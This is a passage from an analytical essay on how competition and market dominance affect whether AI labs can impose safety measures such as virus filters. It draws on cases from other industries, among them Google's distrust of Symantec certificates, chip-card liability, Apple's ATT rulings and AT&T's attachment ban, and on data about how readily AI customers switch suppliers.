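Other researchers have found that firms behave better when they face more competition. In *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue* (2010), Daniel Fernández-Kranz and Juan Santaló compared American firms' social responsibility scores, compiled for investors by the ratings company KLD. Firms in more competitive industries had higher scores and polluted less. Environmental performance was also better when firms faced more competition from imports, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects permanent differences between industries.

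Fernández-Kranz and Santaló interpret this as firms strategically using good conduct to stand out from their rivals. If so, their finding is compatible with the one about garages. Firms advertise good deeds that customers or investors like, but drivers who fail an emissions test won't like the garage more because its strictness keeps the air cleaner. A social responsibility score is also a poor measure of a firm's willingness to annoy its customers, because it mostly reflects policies that outsiders can see and approve of.

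*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarizing its authors' research, reports similar results. Firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. After engaging in misconduct, firms did worse in their product markets, but the effect was significant only for those that faced competition, presumably because their customers could switch to a competitor.

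The injury rates fit the grouping less neatly because safer workplaces protect employees, not customers. But a firm has its own reasons to prevent injuries, since they cost it money through lost time and higher insurance, and a dangerous employer may have trouble hiring. A garage, by contrast, pays nothing when a stranger's child develops asthma. The same firms also tended to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals, so their lower injury rates may result from how they were managed and not directly from competition.

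### Which AI measures these cases resemble

A virus filter is most like the exhaust test. The vaccine student wants an answer just as the driver wants a pass, both know immediately whether they got it, and the people put at risk are strangers. If AI users behave like drivers, competition from close rivals will push labs to loosen their filters, and new labs that badly need customers will loosen theirs the most.

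Two differences between the cases probably help the lab. First, a car that fails its test is usually polluting, but most of the people a virus filter blocks are harmless, so a lab can please many of them by making the filter more accurate, without putting anyone in danger. Second, a garage can cheat for one driver in private, while a lab usually sets a filter for very many users, and outsiders can test it. But the garages were breaking the law, whereas a lab can be openly lenient, and even advertise it, where no law requires a filter.

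Credit ratings are a better guide to outside safety audits than to anything a lab does to its users. If labs choose and pay their auditors, each auditor has a reason to please the lab. Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that adding more auditors could make this worse, though Bae and colleagues' results suggest that it might not. Having a government assign auditors to labs would avoid the problem, because auditors would no longer need to please labs to get their business.

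Some AI safety measures, such as more reliable medical advice and stronger safeguards against leaks of private conversations, protect the user, as good hospital care protects the patient. Competition should improve these if users can see the difference and are profitable to serve. Users will often notice that a chatbot has invented a court case, but they can rarely judge how well a lab protects their data until something goes wrong. Free users may also cost a lab more than they bring in, as hip replacements seem to have done for NHS hospitals. In that case competition may do little to improve their safety. The comparison is imperfect because a lab may want free users even at a loss, if it hopes they will subscribe later or earns money by showing them advertisements.

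A refusal to discuss drug doses protects the user too, but she may see it as a defect. Competition pushes companies to give customers what they want, even when something else would be better for them. Rival labs would therefore probably avoid such refusals, as competing garages avoid failing cars on exhaust tests, unless the labs sell mainly to employers who prefer the refusals.

The closest AI equivalent of charter value is the profit a lab expects to make in later years. A lab that loses money today can still have a lot to lose from a disaster if investors expect it to become very profitable. Rose's results suggest that present finances also matter, because a lab short of cash may cut its testing budget even if its prospects are good. The comparison with banks is weakest while labs are still competing for the lead. A protected bank could keep its future profits by avoiding trouble, but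 a lab in a close race may believe it must take risks to earn any.

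## How dominant firms in other industries imposed rules on their users

The studies of garages and hospitals estimate the average effect of having more rivals. We learn little from them about how a single powerful company gets people to accept an unwelcome rule, or why it sometimes gives up. Individual cases help with that, although in most of them those who disliked the rule were businesses that depended on the company, such as shops that took its payment cards. An AI lab has customers like these, because many companies build products on its models, but it also has millions of individual users, who can leave more easily.

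### Google and Symantec's certificates

A web browser uses a digital certificate to tell a bank's real website from a copy. The certificate is a file in which a company, called a certificate authority, vouches for the site's identity. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts and shows a warning when a site's certificate comes from anyone else. A careless authority endangers even people who have never heard of it, because a thief who gets a false certificate from it could pose as their bank.

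In 2017, Google decided to remove Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, from the list of authorities Chrome trusted. Chrome accounted for more than half of web browsing at the time. The dispute began with 127 certificates that Symantec had issued improperly. Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates* puts the eventual count at 30,000. Symantec replied that Google was exaggerating, that only the original 127 were faulty and that they had harmed no consumers.

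Website owners who used Symantec certificates had to replace them, even though they had not caused the problem. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned them that their sites would otherwise break in new versions of the major browsers. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest later that year. Google had first proposed to start in August 2017, but gave owners more time after a long public debate. Owners could get a replacement from any authority that Chrome trusted, according to eWeek's *Google Sets Deadline to Replace Symantec Website Certificates*, and the non-profit Let's Encrypt issued certificates for free. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017).

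Google kept to its plan, and browsers stopped relying on an issuer whose checks had repeatedly failed. Nobody knows how many attacks this prevented.

Chrome's market share made the threat serious, but Google did not act alone. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the withdrawal as a "consensus of cross-browser efforts", and Mozilla planned much the same for Firefox. If only Chrome had refused to open a popular site, many people would have blamed Chrome and opened the site in another browser. Since the other browsers were going to reject the same certificates, switching would not have helped for long. The effect was close to that of a common rule, though no law required it.

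### The card networks and chip readers

Until 2015 most American shops read the magnetic stripe on a payment card, which thieves could copy onto a counterfeit. A chip is much harder to copy because it produces a new code for each purchase. But the bank that had issued the real card usually bore the loss from a counterfeit, so shops had little reason to buy chip readers.

Visa and Mastercard's networks carry most American card payments. From 1 October 2015, the two companies made shops without a working chip reader liable for counterfeit fraud at their tills, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. If a thief copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy to buy a $600 television at one of these shops, the shop would now lose the $600 instead of the bank.

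A shop that did not want to buy a reader could keep its old equipment and risk the losses, or stop taking cards and lose the customers who carried no cash. Many shops complained that they had bought readers but could not use them because banks were behind on certifying the equipment. In March 2016 four out of five merchants had yet to switch theirs on, and some joined a lawsuit over the fraud bills they faced while they waited. That spring, new software cut the time a card had to stay in the reader to about two seconds. In the summer Visa temporarily stopped banks from charging shops for counterfeit fraud of less than $25. The networks kept the liability rule, but eventually delayed it until 2021 for petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to convert.

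Visa (2019) reports that counterfeit fraud was 87 per cent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 at shops that had finished upgrading to accept chip cards, and 62 per cent lower across all American merchants. The number of locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 to 3.7 million, about four fifths of the country's storefronts.

Counterfeit fraud fell by 87 per cent at upgraded shops but by only 62 per cent overall, which may partly reflect thieves moving to easier targets. If the upgraded shops had suffered four fifths of the fraud in 2015, for example, fraud at the remaining shops must have risen by 38 per cent. Visa's figures don't include the real proportion, but there were early signs that thieves were moving. *Chip Cards Reduce Fraud for Some Retailers*, from the convenience-store trade association NACS, gives Visa's results for some of the retailers with the most fraud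 in late 2015. Fraud fell significantly at five that had upgraded and rose by 11.4 per cent at five that had not.

Thieves could also shop online, where purchases don't use the chip. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Some of that increase came from the growth of online shopping. Even so, a measure can work where a firm enforces it and do much less good overall. For example, an AI lab's virus filter does much less good if the most dangerous user switches to an open-weight model.

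Visa and Mastercard also had commercial reasons for the rule, which moved losses from card-issuing banks to shops and made cards safer. The rule shows how effectively a dominant network can impose a security measure, but the networks did not have to give up profit to protect third parties.

### Payment companies and adult games

In 2025, pressure from payment companies changed what people could buy on two online game stores, Steam and itch.io. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had complained to the companies that year about games on the stores with themes of rape and incest. Online stores reach the card networks through processors such as Stripe and PayPal, so a store that loses a processor can lose most of its income.

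Steam, the dominant store for PC games, changed its rules in July 2025 to forbid some adult content under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Eight days later, itch.io removed every adult game from its search and browsing pages. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explained that it had more than two million pages and could not trust creators' labels to identify the games in question. It described itself as a small company with "limited ability to 'push back'". If PayPal had dropped it, itch.io could not have paid many of its creators, including those who had never made an adult game.

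Mastercard denied responsibility for the removal of NSFW games in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), stating that it had not evaluated any game and allowed "all lawful purchases". Valve, which owns Steam, told PC Gamer that it had asked to talk to Mastercard directly but heard back only from payment processors, which cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage its brand (*Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*). Both accounts can be true, because a payment network can write a broad rule and leave others to enforce it.

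The rule lets Mastercard decide "in its sole discretion" what might harm its reputation. The games that Steam and itch.io removed were legal in the United States, as PC Gamer notes. A processor may face a penalty if it allows too much, but loses only a little business if it bans too much. The processors therefore had a reason to demand more than the campaigners had asked for, and itch.io had a reason to remove even more than that. Creators of harmless adult games suffered most of the harm.

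Developers had few alternatives. The International Game Developers Association recommended two processors that accept adult businesses, but PC Gamer notes that both take the major cards, so the card networks' rules still apply. Yet 404 Media reports that itch.io soon relisted free adult games while it continued to negotiate over paid ones. The payment companies' power extended only to games that people paid for. The companies made some offensive games harder to buy, but there is no evidence that this reduced sexual violence.

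The restrictions later drew political attention in the United States. *Directeur FTC keurt blokkade voor de aanschaf van bepaalde games af* (Beckers, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sent letters to PayPal, Mastercard and others warning them about cutting off access to goods and services.

The case also suggests why a dominant firm might act for outsiders. Collective Shout could press a handful of companies that thousands of developers all needed, instead of having to persuade the developers themselves. A dominant AI lab would attract similar campaigns. Some campaigners would ask it to protect against serious harm, and others to suppress things that are merely distasteful.

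### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple tried and failed to impose a measure that protected people other than its customers. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compute a numerical fingerprint of each photo and compare it with fingerprints from child-protection organisations. After about thirty matches, Apple's staff would look at the flagged images and report any abuse. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

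If market power makes it easier to impose rules, Apple was well placed to impose the scan. About half the phones in use in the United States were iPhones, and owners who switched to Android would lose apps and compatibility with friends' devices and have to change their habits. Owners who disliked the scan could also keep their phones and avoid it by turning off iCloud photo storage. Well-informed abusers could do the same, which limited what the plan could achieve.

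Most of the opposition came from cryptographers, civil liberties groups, journalists and some of Apple's own employees. More than 90 organisations signed an open letter asking Apple to abandon the plan. They mainly objected that a system able to search phones for one kind of image could search for others, so a government might order Apple to look for political material. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the matching software and made two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches, and that it would refuse government demands to widen the search.

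Apple paused the plan in September, four weeks after announcing it, and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. In 2023 Apple executive Erik Neuenschwander told a child-safety group that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to broader surveillance. Some victims of abuse sued Apple in 2024 for abandoning the scan.

Lost customers cannot explain Apple's retreat, because the scan had not yet affected anyone. Apple's revenue reached a record of about $124 billion in the last quarter of 2021, but that is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Apple may have feared for its reputation, since it had spent years advertising the iPhone as private. It may also have decided that its critics were right. Its size probably made the criticism worse, because a government that wants to search people's phones gains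 far more from a system on a billion devices than from one on a few thousand.

So an unpopular measure can still seriously harm a firm whose users stay. In the logit model, the whole cost of a filter came from customers who left or needed a lower price to stay. Apple also had to consider resentful staff, hostile experts and what governments might demand next. None of these depends much on how many people buy an Android phone.

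### AT&T's ban on attachments

A firm can also call a rule protective when the rule mostly protects the firm's own sales. For much of the twentieth century, AT&T provided most American telephone service. It rented telephones to its customers and forbade them to attach any device it had not supplied. AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole network and other companies' equipment could spoil calls or injure repair workers.

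AT&T banned its customers from using the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup with no electrical parts that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone service, sided with AT&T in 1955 because the cup made the speaker slightly harder to understand. A federal appeals court disagreed a year later, noting that a caller could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. It held that customers may use a telephone in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

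AT&T accepted such simple attachments but continued to forbid most others. Its next major opponent was Thomas Carter, who sold the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio so that someone in a distant oilfield could talk to a caller on an ordinary telephone. In 1968 the FCC found that the device did no material harm to the network and struck down the ban, but it allowed AT&T to set technical standards against devices that did cause harm.

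AT&T's customers had no realistic alternative, so its ban on connecting other companies' equipment lasted until a regulator and a court intervened. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective box from it before connecting such equipment. In the 1970s the FCC replaced the boxes with a registration scheme that let any manufacturer sell equipment that met published standards, and cheap answering machines, fax machines and modems followed.

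In 1970, a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled attachments could harm workers and the telephone network, but found that equipment standards could prevent this. AT&T's ban on other companies' equipment was much broader than safety required, and AT&T profited from the broader ban because it also made telephones. A dominant AI lab could do something similar by citing safety to keep other companies' tools from working with its models. A useful test is whether the lab would accept a published standard that its competitors could meet.

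### Facebook's privacy terms

Market power can also lead a firm to protect its users less. Dina Srinivasan argued in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that Facebook's privacy terms worsened as its rivals disappeared. Because the service was free, she treated the personal data users had to give up as its real price.

When Facebook was new, it offered people more privacy than its larger rival, MySpace. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends, but shut it down after protests and a lawsuit. In 2010 it began offering other websites its "Like" button, which could also let Facebook see who visited them. Facebook said publicly that it would not use this information for advertising, but in 2014 it announced that it would. By then MySpace had declined, Google's rival network had failed to catch on, and Facebook had bought Instagram. Srinivasan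 concluded that people still wanted privacy but no longer had a good alternative that offered it.

One reply is that the timing is weak evidence, because websites and apps with plenty of competitors also tracked their users more in the same years. They did so because advertisers paid more for the data and smartphones produced more of it. Facebook might have done the same with three strong rivals. If the extra revenue also paid for better features, some users may have preferred the result. Facebook's market power is also in dispute. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the US government's claim that Facebook's parent company, Meta, holds a monopoly, partly because TikTok and YouTube compete for the same users' time. The government appealed. The ruling concerned Meta's position at the time of the trial, so it does not refute Srinivasan's account of 2014.

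Her argument is consistent with the theory that a firm with captive users has little reason to provide a protection that only those users value. But the evidence comes from one company whose competition, technology and advertising market all changed in the same decade, so it cannot establish how much of the change in privacy was due to dominance.

### The law's demands on a dominant firm

European Union law allows a firm to be dominant, but Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids it to abuse that position, including by imposing unfair terms. A small company can therefore adopt a rule that would be illegal for a dominant one. The clearest recent test of this law concerns App Tracking Transparency (ATT), a privacy measure that Apple introduced in April 2021.

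Under Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) rules, an iPhone app has to ask permission before it tracks its user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app cannot get the identifier that advertisers use to recognise the phone. Most users refused. PPC Land (2026) gives reported consent rates of 11 to 15 per cent after the launch, and an industry average of 38 per cent in early 2026. *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen* (Dachwitz, 2026) says Meta expected to lose $10 billion in revenue in the first year. App makers could hardly abandon the iPhone. The Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, found that up to 60 per cent of app publishers' turnover came through Apple's distribution system.

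France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted privacy as a legitimate aim and agreed that Apple may protect users more than the law requires. But it held that a dominant platform has a "specific responsibility" to pursue that aim without needlessly harming the companies that depend on it.

The authority objected to how Apple had implemented ATT. Apple's prompt did not satisfy French privacy law, so app makers also had to show their own consent screen. Users had to agree twice to allow tracking, but a single refusal was enough to block it. If half of users would agree to each screen, independently, only a quarter would give both consents. For advertising in its own apps, Apple at first did not ask for consent, and later asked only once. Small publishers suffered most, because they had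 less data of their own to use than Meta or Google.

France's privacy regulator had advised that a "marginal improvement" to the prompt could combine the two requests and still protect users. This advice was central to the finding that Apple's method was disproportionate, because Apple could have achieved its aim with less harm to others.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached a similar conclusion in December and fined Apple €98.6 million. It found that Apple had imposed the terms unilaterally and could have protected users just as well with a single consent request. MediaLaws' *Privacy Protection or Abuse of a Dominant Position?* reports that Italy's privacy regulator welcomed protection beyond the legal minimum but considered it Apple's choice rather than a legal duty.

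The Italian authority also thought that Apple gained from the rule, because apps that earned less from advertising would charge users instead and Apple would take a commission. The evidence for this is weak so far. According to PPC Land, a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler found that ATT raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points. But that figure excludes in-app purchases, on which Apple also takes a commission.

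Apple appealed against the French decision, and in April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal made a procedural ruling but had yet to decide the merits, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*. MacRumors' *Apple Hit With Supersized Fine in Italy Over an iPhone Privacy Feature* (2025) reports that Apple also said it would appeal in Italy. Meanwhile, the prompt remained in place. In *Apple ATT* (2026), the French advertising and publishing associations Alliance Digitale, GESTE, SRI and UDECAM complained that Apple had changed nothing six months after the French decision. In January 2026 a Paris court declined their request to suspend ATT. The two fines together amount to roughly one day of Apple's profit, so they gave Apple little financial reason to act quickly.

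Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, got Apple to change the design instead. It closed its case in August 2026 after Apple agreed to remove the warning-hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the prompt, and to let app makers combine the two requests. App makers will also get 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, up from a sentence or two. The commitments run for seven years.

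ZAW (2026), the German advertising industry's association, said the decision confirmed the core of its complaint. But PPC Land reports that the case ended without a fine or a finding that Apple broke the law, and Apple rejected the authority's preliminary view. The binding commitments cover Germany, though *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* (Inverardi, Ersen and Seythal, 2026) reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. In September a new British lawsuit sought £2 billion on behalf of app developers (Tsai, 2026, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*). Apple replied that it was "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers" (Holt, 2026, *Apple has been sued for $2.7 billion over App Tracking Transparency rules*).

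If the courts uphold this approach, a dominant AI lab could still run a virus filter in Europe. Its legal case would be weaker if it made every company that builds a biology tool on its model check each user's identity but required no check for its own biology assistant. The lab would also have to consider whether a less burdensome check would work as well. A lab with close rivals would not face these duties under Article 102, so dominance can make a rule harder to defend in court even though it makes the rule easier to impose on users. American law is generally more permissive. It has no comparable requirement that a monopolist's rules be proportionate, and courts mostly consider whether the rules unlawfully shut out rivals.

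### Why some rules held

The rules that survived shared two advantages. Each firm controlled something the affected businesses could not do without, and most of those businesses could afford to comply.

| Rule | What the affected businesses needed | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Google's withdrawal of trust from Symantec | Access to Chrome's users | Replace a certificate |
| Card networks' liability shift | Card payments | Install a chip reader or risk fraud losses |
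| Payment companies' pressure on game stores | Card payments | Remove some adult games |
| Apple's tracking prompt | Access to iPhone users | Ask permission |

A measurable standard also helped. Both the businesses and the dominant firm could check whether a certificate came from a trusted authority or a chip reader worked, so the businesses knew when they had done enough. The payment companies' rule on games had no such standard, which is partly why it caught so many harmless ones.

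A virus filter has these advantages only in part. A lab controls a chokepoint only for abilities that its rivals and open-weight models lack. The standard is also less clear, because the same question about a viral protein can come from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. A graduate student whom the filter blocks by mistake cannot comply, because she has nothing to fix. An identity check would at least let her prove that she works in a university laboratory and then get her answer, much as a website owner could replace a certificate. This suggests that an AI lab would find it easier to impose restrictions that legitimate users can satisfy than ones they can only put up with.

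These famous cases are also a biased sample. Suppose dominant firms consider a hundred unpopular rules over a decade, abandon fifty before announcing them and impose forty that hardly anyone notices. Journalists and courts deal mainly with the other ten, and a rule reaches court only if somebody considers it worth suing over. The survival rate among those ten is therefore a poor guide to a dominant firm's chances with its next rule.

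The cases also include few weaker firms that tried to impose similar rules, so we cannot tell how much dominance contributed. Mozilla is a partial exception because it also stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, even though Firefox had far fewer users than Chrome. But Mozilla knew that Chrome would do the same.

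## How readily AI customers change supplier

Google could make websites replace their certificates because most people browsed with Chrome. No AI lab has that much power over businesses or software developers, and the leading supplier to both groups has changed within the past two years. OpenAI comes closer to having such power over consumers.

### Who has the customers

Sam Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in October 2025, and in the same month Google claimed 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. The counts are hard to compare because Google's includes people who open Gemini only once a month. Many people use both. The counts are more than a year old, but they show that OpenAI had a large lead and that its users already had a well-known alternative. Most of them pay nothing for either product, so they can try the other one in a few minutes.

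The best figures for businesses come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 85,000 American firms. Ramp counts a business as a lab's customer in any month when it paid the lab anything. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8 per cent of these businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. The share paying SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) rose from 4.1 per cent in September to 6.3 per cent in October.

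Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology companies, and its data leave out large firms that manage their spending through suppliers such as American Express (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). The data also exclude free accounts and employees' personal subscriptions. Google's share, 4.5 per cent in January, is probably an underestimate, since many firms get Gemini as part of a wider office or cloud contract.

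Even so, the balance among these businesses changed strikingly fast. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had two and a half times as many paying businesses as Anthropic in October 2025. Six months later, OpenAI had fewer than Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

| Month | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
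| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI's figure rose by seven points between April and June after barely moving all winter, so Ramp may have changed how it counts. Comparing the two labs within the same month is safer than comparing one lab's figures across months.

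The newest technology companies were the first to move to Anthropic. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* found that by March, 66 per cent of venture-backed businesses paid Anthropic and 59 per cent paid OpenAI, while OpenAI still led among all businesses.

### Paying two labs at once

The table counts a business that pays two labs under both, so its percentages are not market shares. In October 2026, the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI. So at least 28.6 per cent of businesses paid both labs, which is half of those that paid for AI.

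OpenAI lost very few businesses while Anthropic was catching up. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found in January that 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and that about 4 per cent of each lab's business customers cancelled each month. Ramp concluded that businesses were adding Anthropic and keeping OpenAI. Still, a monthly cancellation rate of 4 per cent is not especially low. If every customer were equally likely to cancel and none came back, a lab would lose almost two fifths of its customers in a year.

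If a business already pays two labs and one adds a filter it dislikes, it can easily send the affected work to the other lab the same day and keep both contracts. The first lab would lose revenue, but Ramp's count of paying businesses would stay the same because the business would still be a customer.

Spending is therefore a better guide to a lab's position than the number of businesses that pay it. Ramp tracks what some of its customers spend on tokens, the small chunks of text by which labs charge for heavy use. In the week ending 23 October 2026, Anthropic received 60.5 per cent of this spending and OpenAI 35.1 per cent, compared with 51.3 and 44.2 per cent four weeks earlier. If that shift was real, customers moved a lot of work between two suppliers they already had. But Kharazian's figures for all of October show spending on OpenAI growing slightly faster than spending on Anthropic,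 so much of the weekly change may be noise. Ramp also warns that the customers whose token spending it tracks aren't representative.

According to Kharazian, 1 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from that group. Half of these top firms spend more than $10,200 per employee each month, while the median business that pays for AI spends about $16. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A lab may therefore lose more revenue from a safety change that annoys the engineering departments of five large customers than from one that annoys a million occasional users.

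*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's long commitments to pay for computing power with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. (An S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the public.) *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. High fixed costs and customers who can easily leave put Anthropic in a position like that of the small firm in the logit example, which a modest loss of customers could make unprofitable. But Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand. A lab without much market power can afford an unpopular filter for quite a while if its investors have given it enough money.

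### How developers choose a model

Developers who build AI into their own software can probably change supplier most easily. Many of them use OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of models through a single connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers usage on OpenRouter during 2025 and records of the models that firms used on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, between mid-2023 and mid-2025. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and app makers, and nearly half of their recent usage was for programming.

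Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 50 per cent in early 2025. Google then took the lead with just over 40 per cent, and in late August xAI won much of both labs' business with a cheap coding model. The ten leading models in December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of that month's tokens, and none of them had been on the market in February.

Usage was more concentrated within particular kinds of work. Programming, health and marketing were each about as concentrated as a market with two or three equally sized firms. Translation was even more concentrated, but its users paid only about 17 cents per million input tokens and chose some of the less capable models. A lab with most of the translation business probably has little power over these customers, because they could switch to many other cheap models.

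Open-weight models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Their share of tokens rose from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent in December. If developers cared only about price and measured ability, the share would have been far higher. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss differences between the models, or that developers value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, worries about privacy or poorer customer support.

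Demirer and colleagues also found a price elasticity of about 1.1, meaning that a 10 per cent higher price went with about 11 per cent less usage. But this estimate compares companies that host the same open-weight model, so a developer who changes host still gets the same model. OpenRouter's own software also sometimes chooses the host, partly on price. We therefore can't use this number to predict how many customers would leave OpenAI or Anthropic over a filter.

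On Azure, slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others gave more than 90 per cent of their usage to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were only experimenting with the rest. Almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm using two models could still have had one supplier. Firms using one model on Azure could also have been using Claude elsewhere. Together with Ramp's payment data, the Azure figures suggest that many firms have a main model and a backup.

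### Who gains when a customer leaves

Some developers stay with a lab even when leaving is easy. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked usage on OpenRouter around three model releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, but use of other labs' models did not visibly change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly without visibly reducing use of other models.

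Claude 3.7 Sonnet also stayed ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Gemini was cheaper ($1.25 per million tokens against $3) and scored higher on a coding test (73 per cent against 60). This may be partly because Google at first limited how much people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fradkin could not tell whether developers saw merits in Claude that the test missed or had built their tools around it. A lab that added a filter would probably keep the developers who stay because of their tools, but it might lose those who stay for the quality of the answers if the filter made the answers worse.

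The move from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 suggests that a lab can introduce an unpopular measure by attaching it to a new model that is clearly better than its old one. Many customers will upgrade anyway, and if some of them go back to the lab's older model, the lab still has their business.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a thesis from New York University's business school, estimated more directly where customers go. It uses 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, ending in February 2026. Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products, each containing one company's models of a similar class. The thesis uses a version of the logit model in which products can compete more closely within a group than between groups, with open-weight models in one group and closed models in the other.

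If one of the leading products became 10 per cent more expensive, usage of another product in the same group would rise by about 1.3 per cent on average, and usage of a product in the other group by less than 0.1 per cent. Substitution was therefore about 15 times as strong within the groups as between them, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 10 to 49. Lisk had to assume how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter, and the model stops giving meaningful results if the assumed figure is high enough.

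A developer who leaves a closed model over its price usually goes to another closed model. If developers respond to refusals in the same way, a rule shared by the few companies that make closed models would leave most of these customers with no alternative they like. But developers may respond differently to refusals, because getting the same refusal from every closed model would give them a reason to try an open-weight one, and a small price rise would not.

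Lisk also found that a 10 per cent rise in a product's price would reduce its usage by only about 8 per cent, so a lab that wanted the most profit today would raise its price. Lisk suggests that labs may be keeping prices low to attract users and make them dependent on their products. If so, a customer who leaves over a filter costs the lab little profit this year but may cost it a lot in later years. However, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed size of the market. Under a different assumption, the same price rise would reduce usage by 11 per cent, and the labs' decision not to raise prices would no longer need explaining.

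### What a refusal costs

People also dislike refusals in themselves, apart from price or ability. Stefan Pasch measured this in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), using nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. He trained a classifier to find the refusals and separate ethical ones from technical ones, such as when a model cannot look something up.

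Ethical refusals won far fewer votes than ordinary answers, and fewer than technical refusals. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the question. This suggests that a lab can annoy users less by explaining its refusals better, while refusing just as many dangerous requests.

A vote against a refusal on Chatbot Arena does not show that a customer would change supplier. Visitors to the site see two answers side by side and lose nothing by choosing the one that does not refuse, whereas a paying subscriber sees only the refusal and may want the same chatbot for many other tasks.

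Refusals may also be rare. Suppose a model would normally win half of its comparisons, and a new filter makes it refuse one request in 200 and lose those comparisons. Its overall win rate falls from 50 per cent to 49.75 per cent. But if the filter blocks a quarter of the vaccine student's questions, the model's win rate with her falls to 37.5 per cent, and she may well cancel. A filter can therefore barely change a lab's average results and still drive away most of the biologists who use the model.

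There is less evidence about paying customers. According to Сизов, Kharazian attributed the disappointing uptake of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 to its price and its data-retention rule. Mowshowitz lists the same rule among the reasons Anthropic struggled relative to its rivals that quarter, along with several unpopular Claude models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. Neither could separate the rule's effect from that of the other factors. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic still rose slightly over the summer, to 43.8 per cent in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, so some customers seem to have avoided Fable 5 while continuing to pay Anthropic.

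### What keeps customers in place

For an individual, the main obstacle to switching may soon be the chatbot's memory. A chatbot that has a record of a user's job, her children's ages and the state of her half-finished novel can give her better answers than one she has just signed up for. She can reduce the loss by asking the old chatbot to list what it has stored about her and pasting the list into the new one. This transfers facts well, but it helps less if she has grown attached to a particular model's conversational style.

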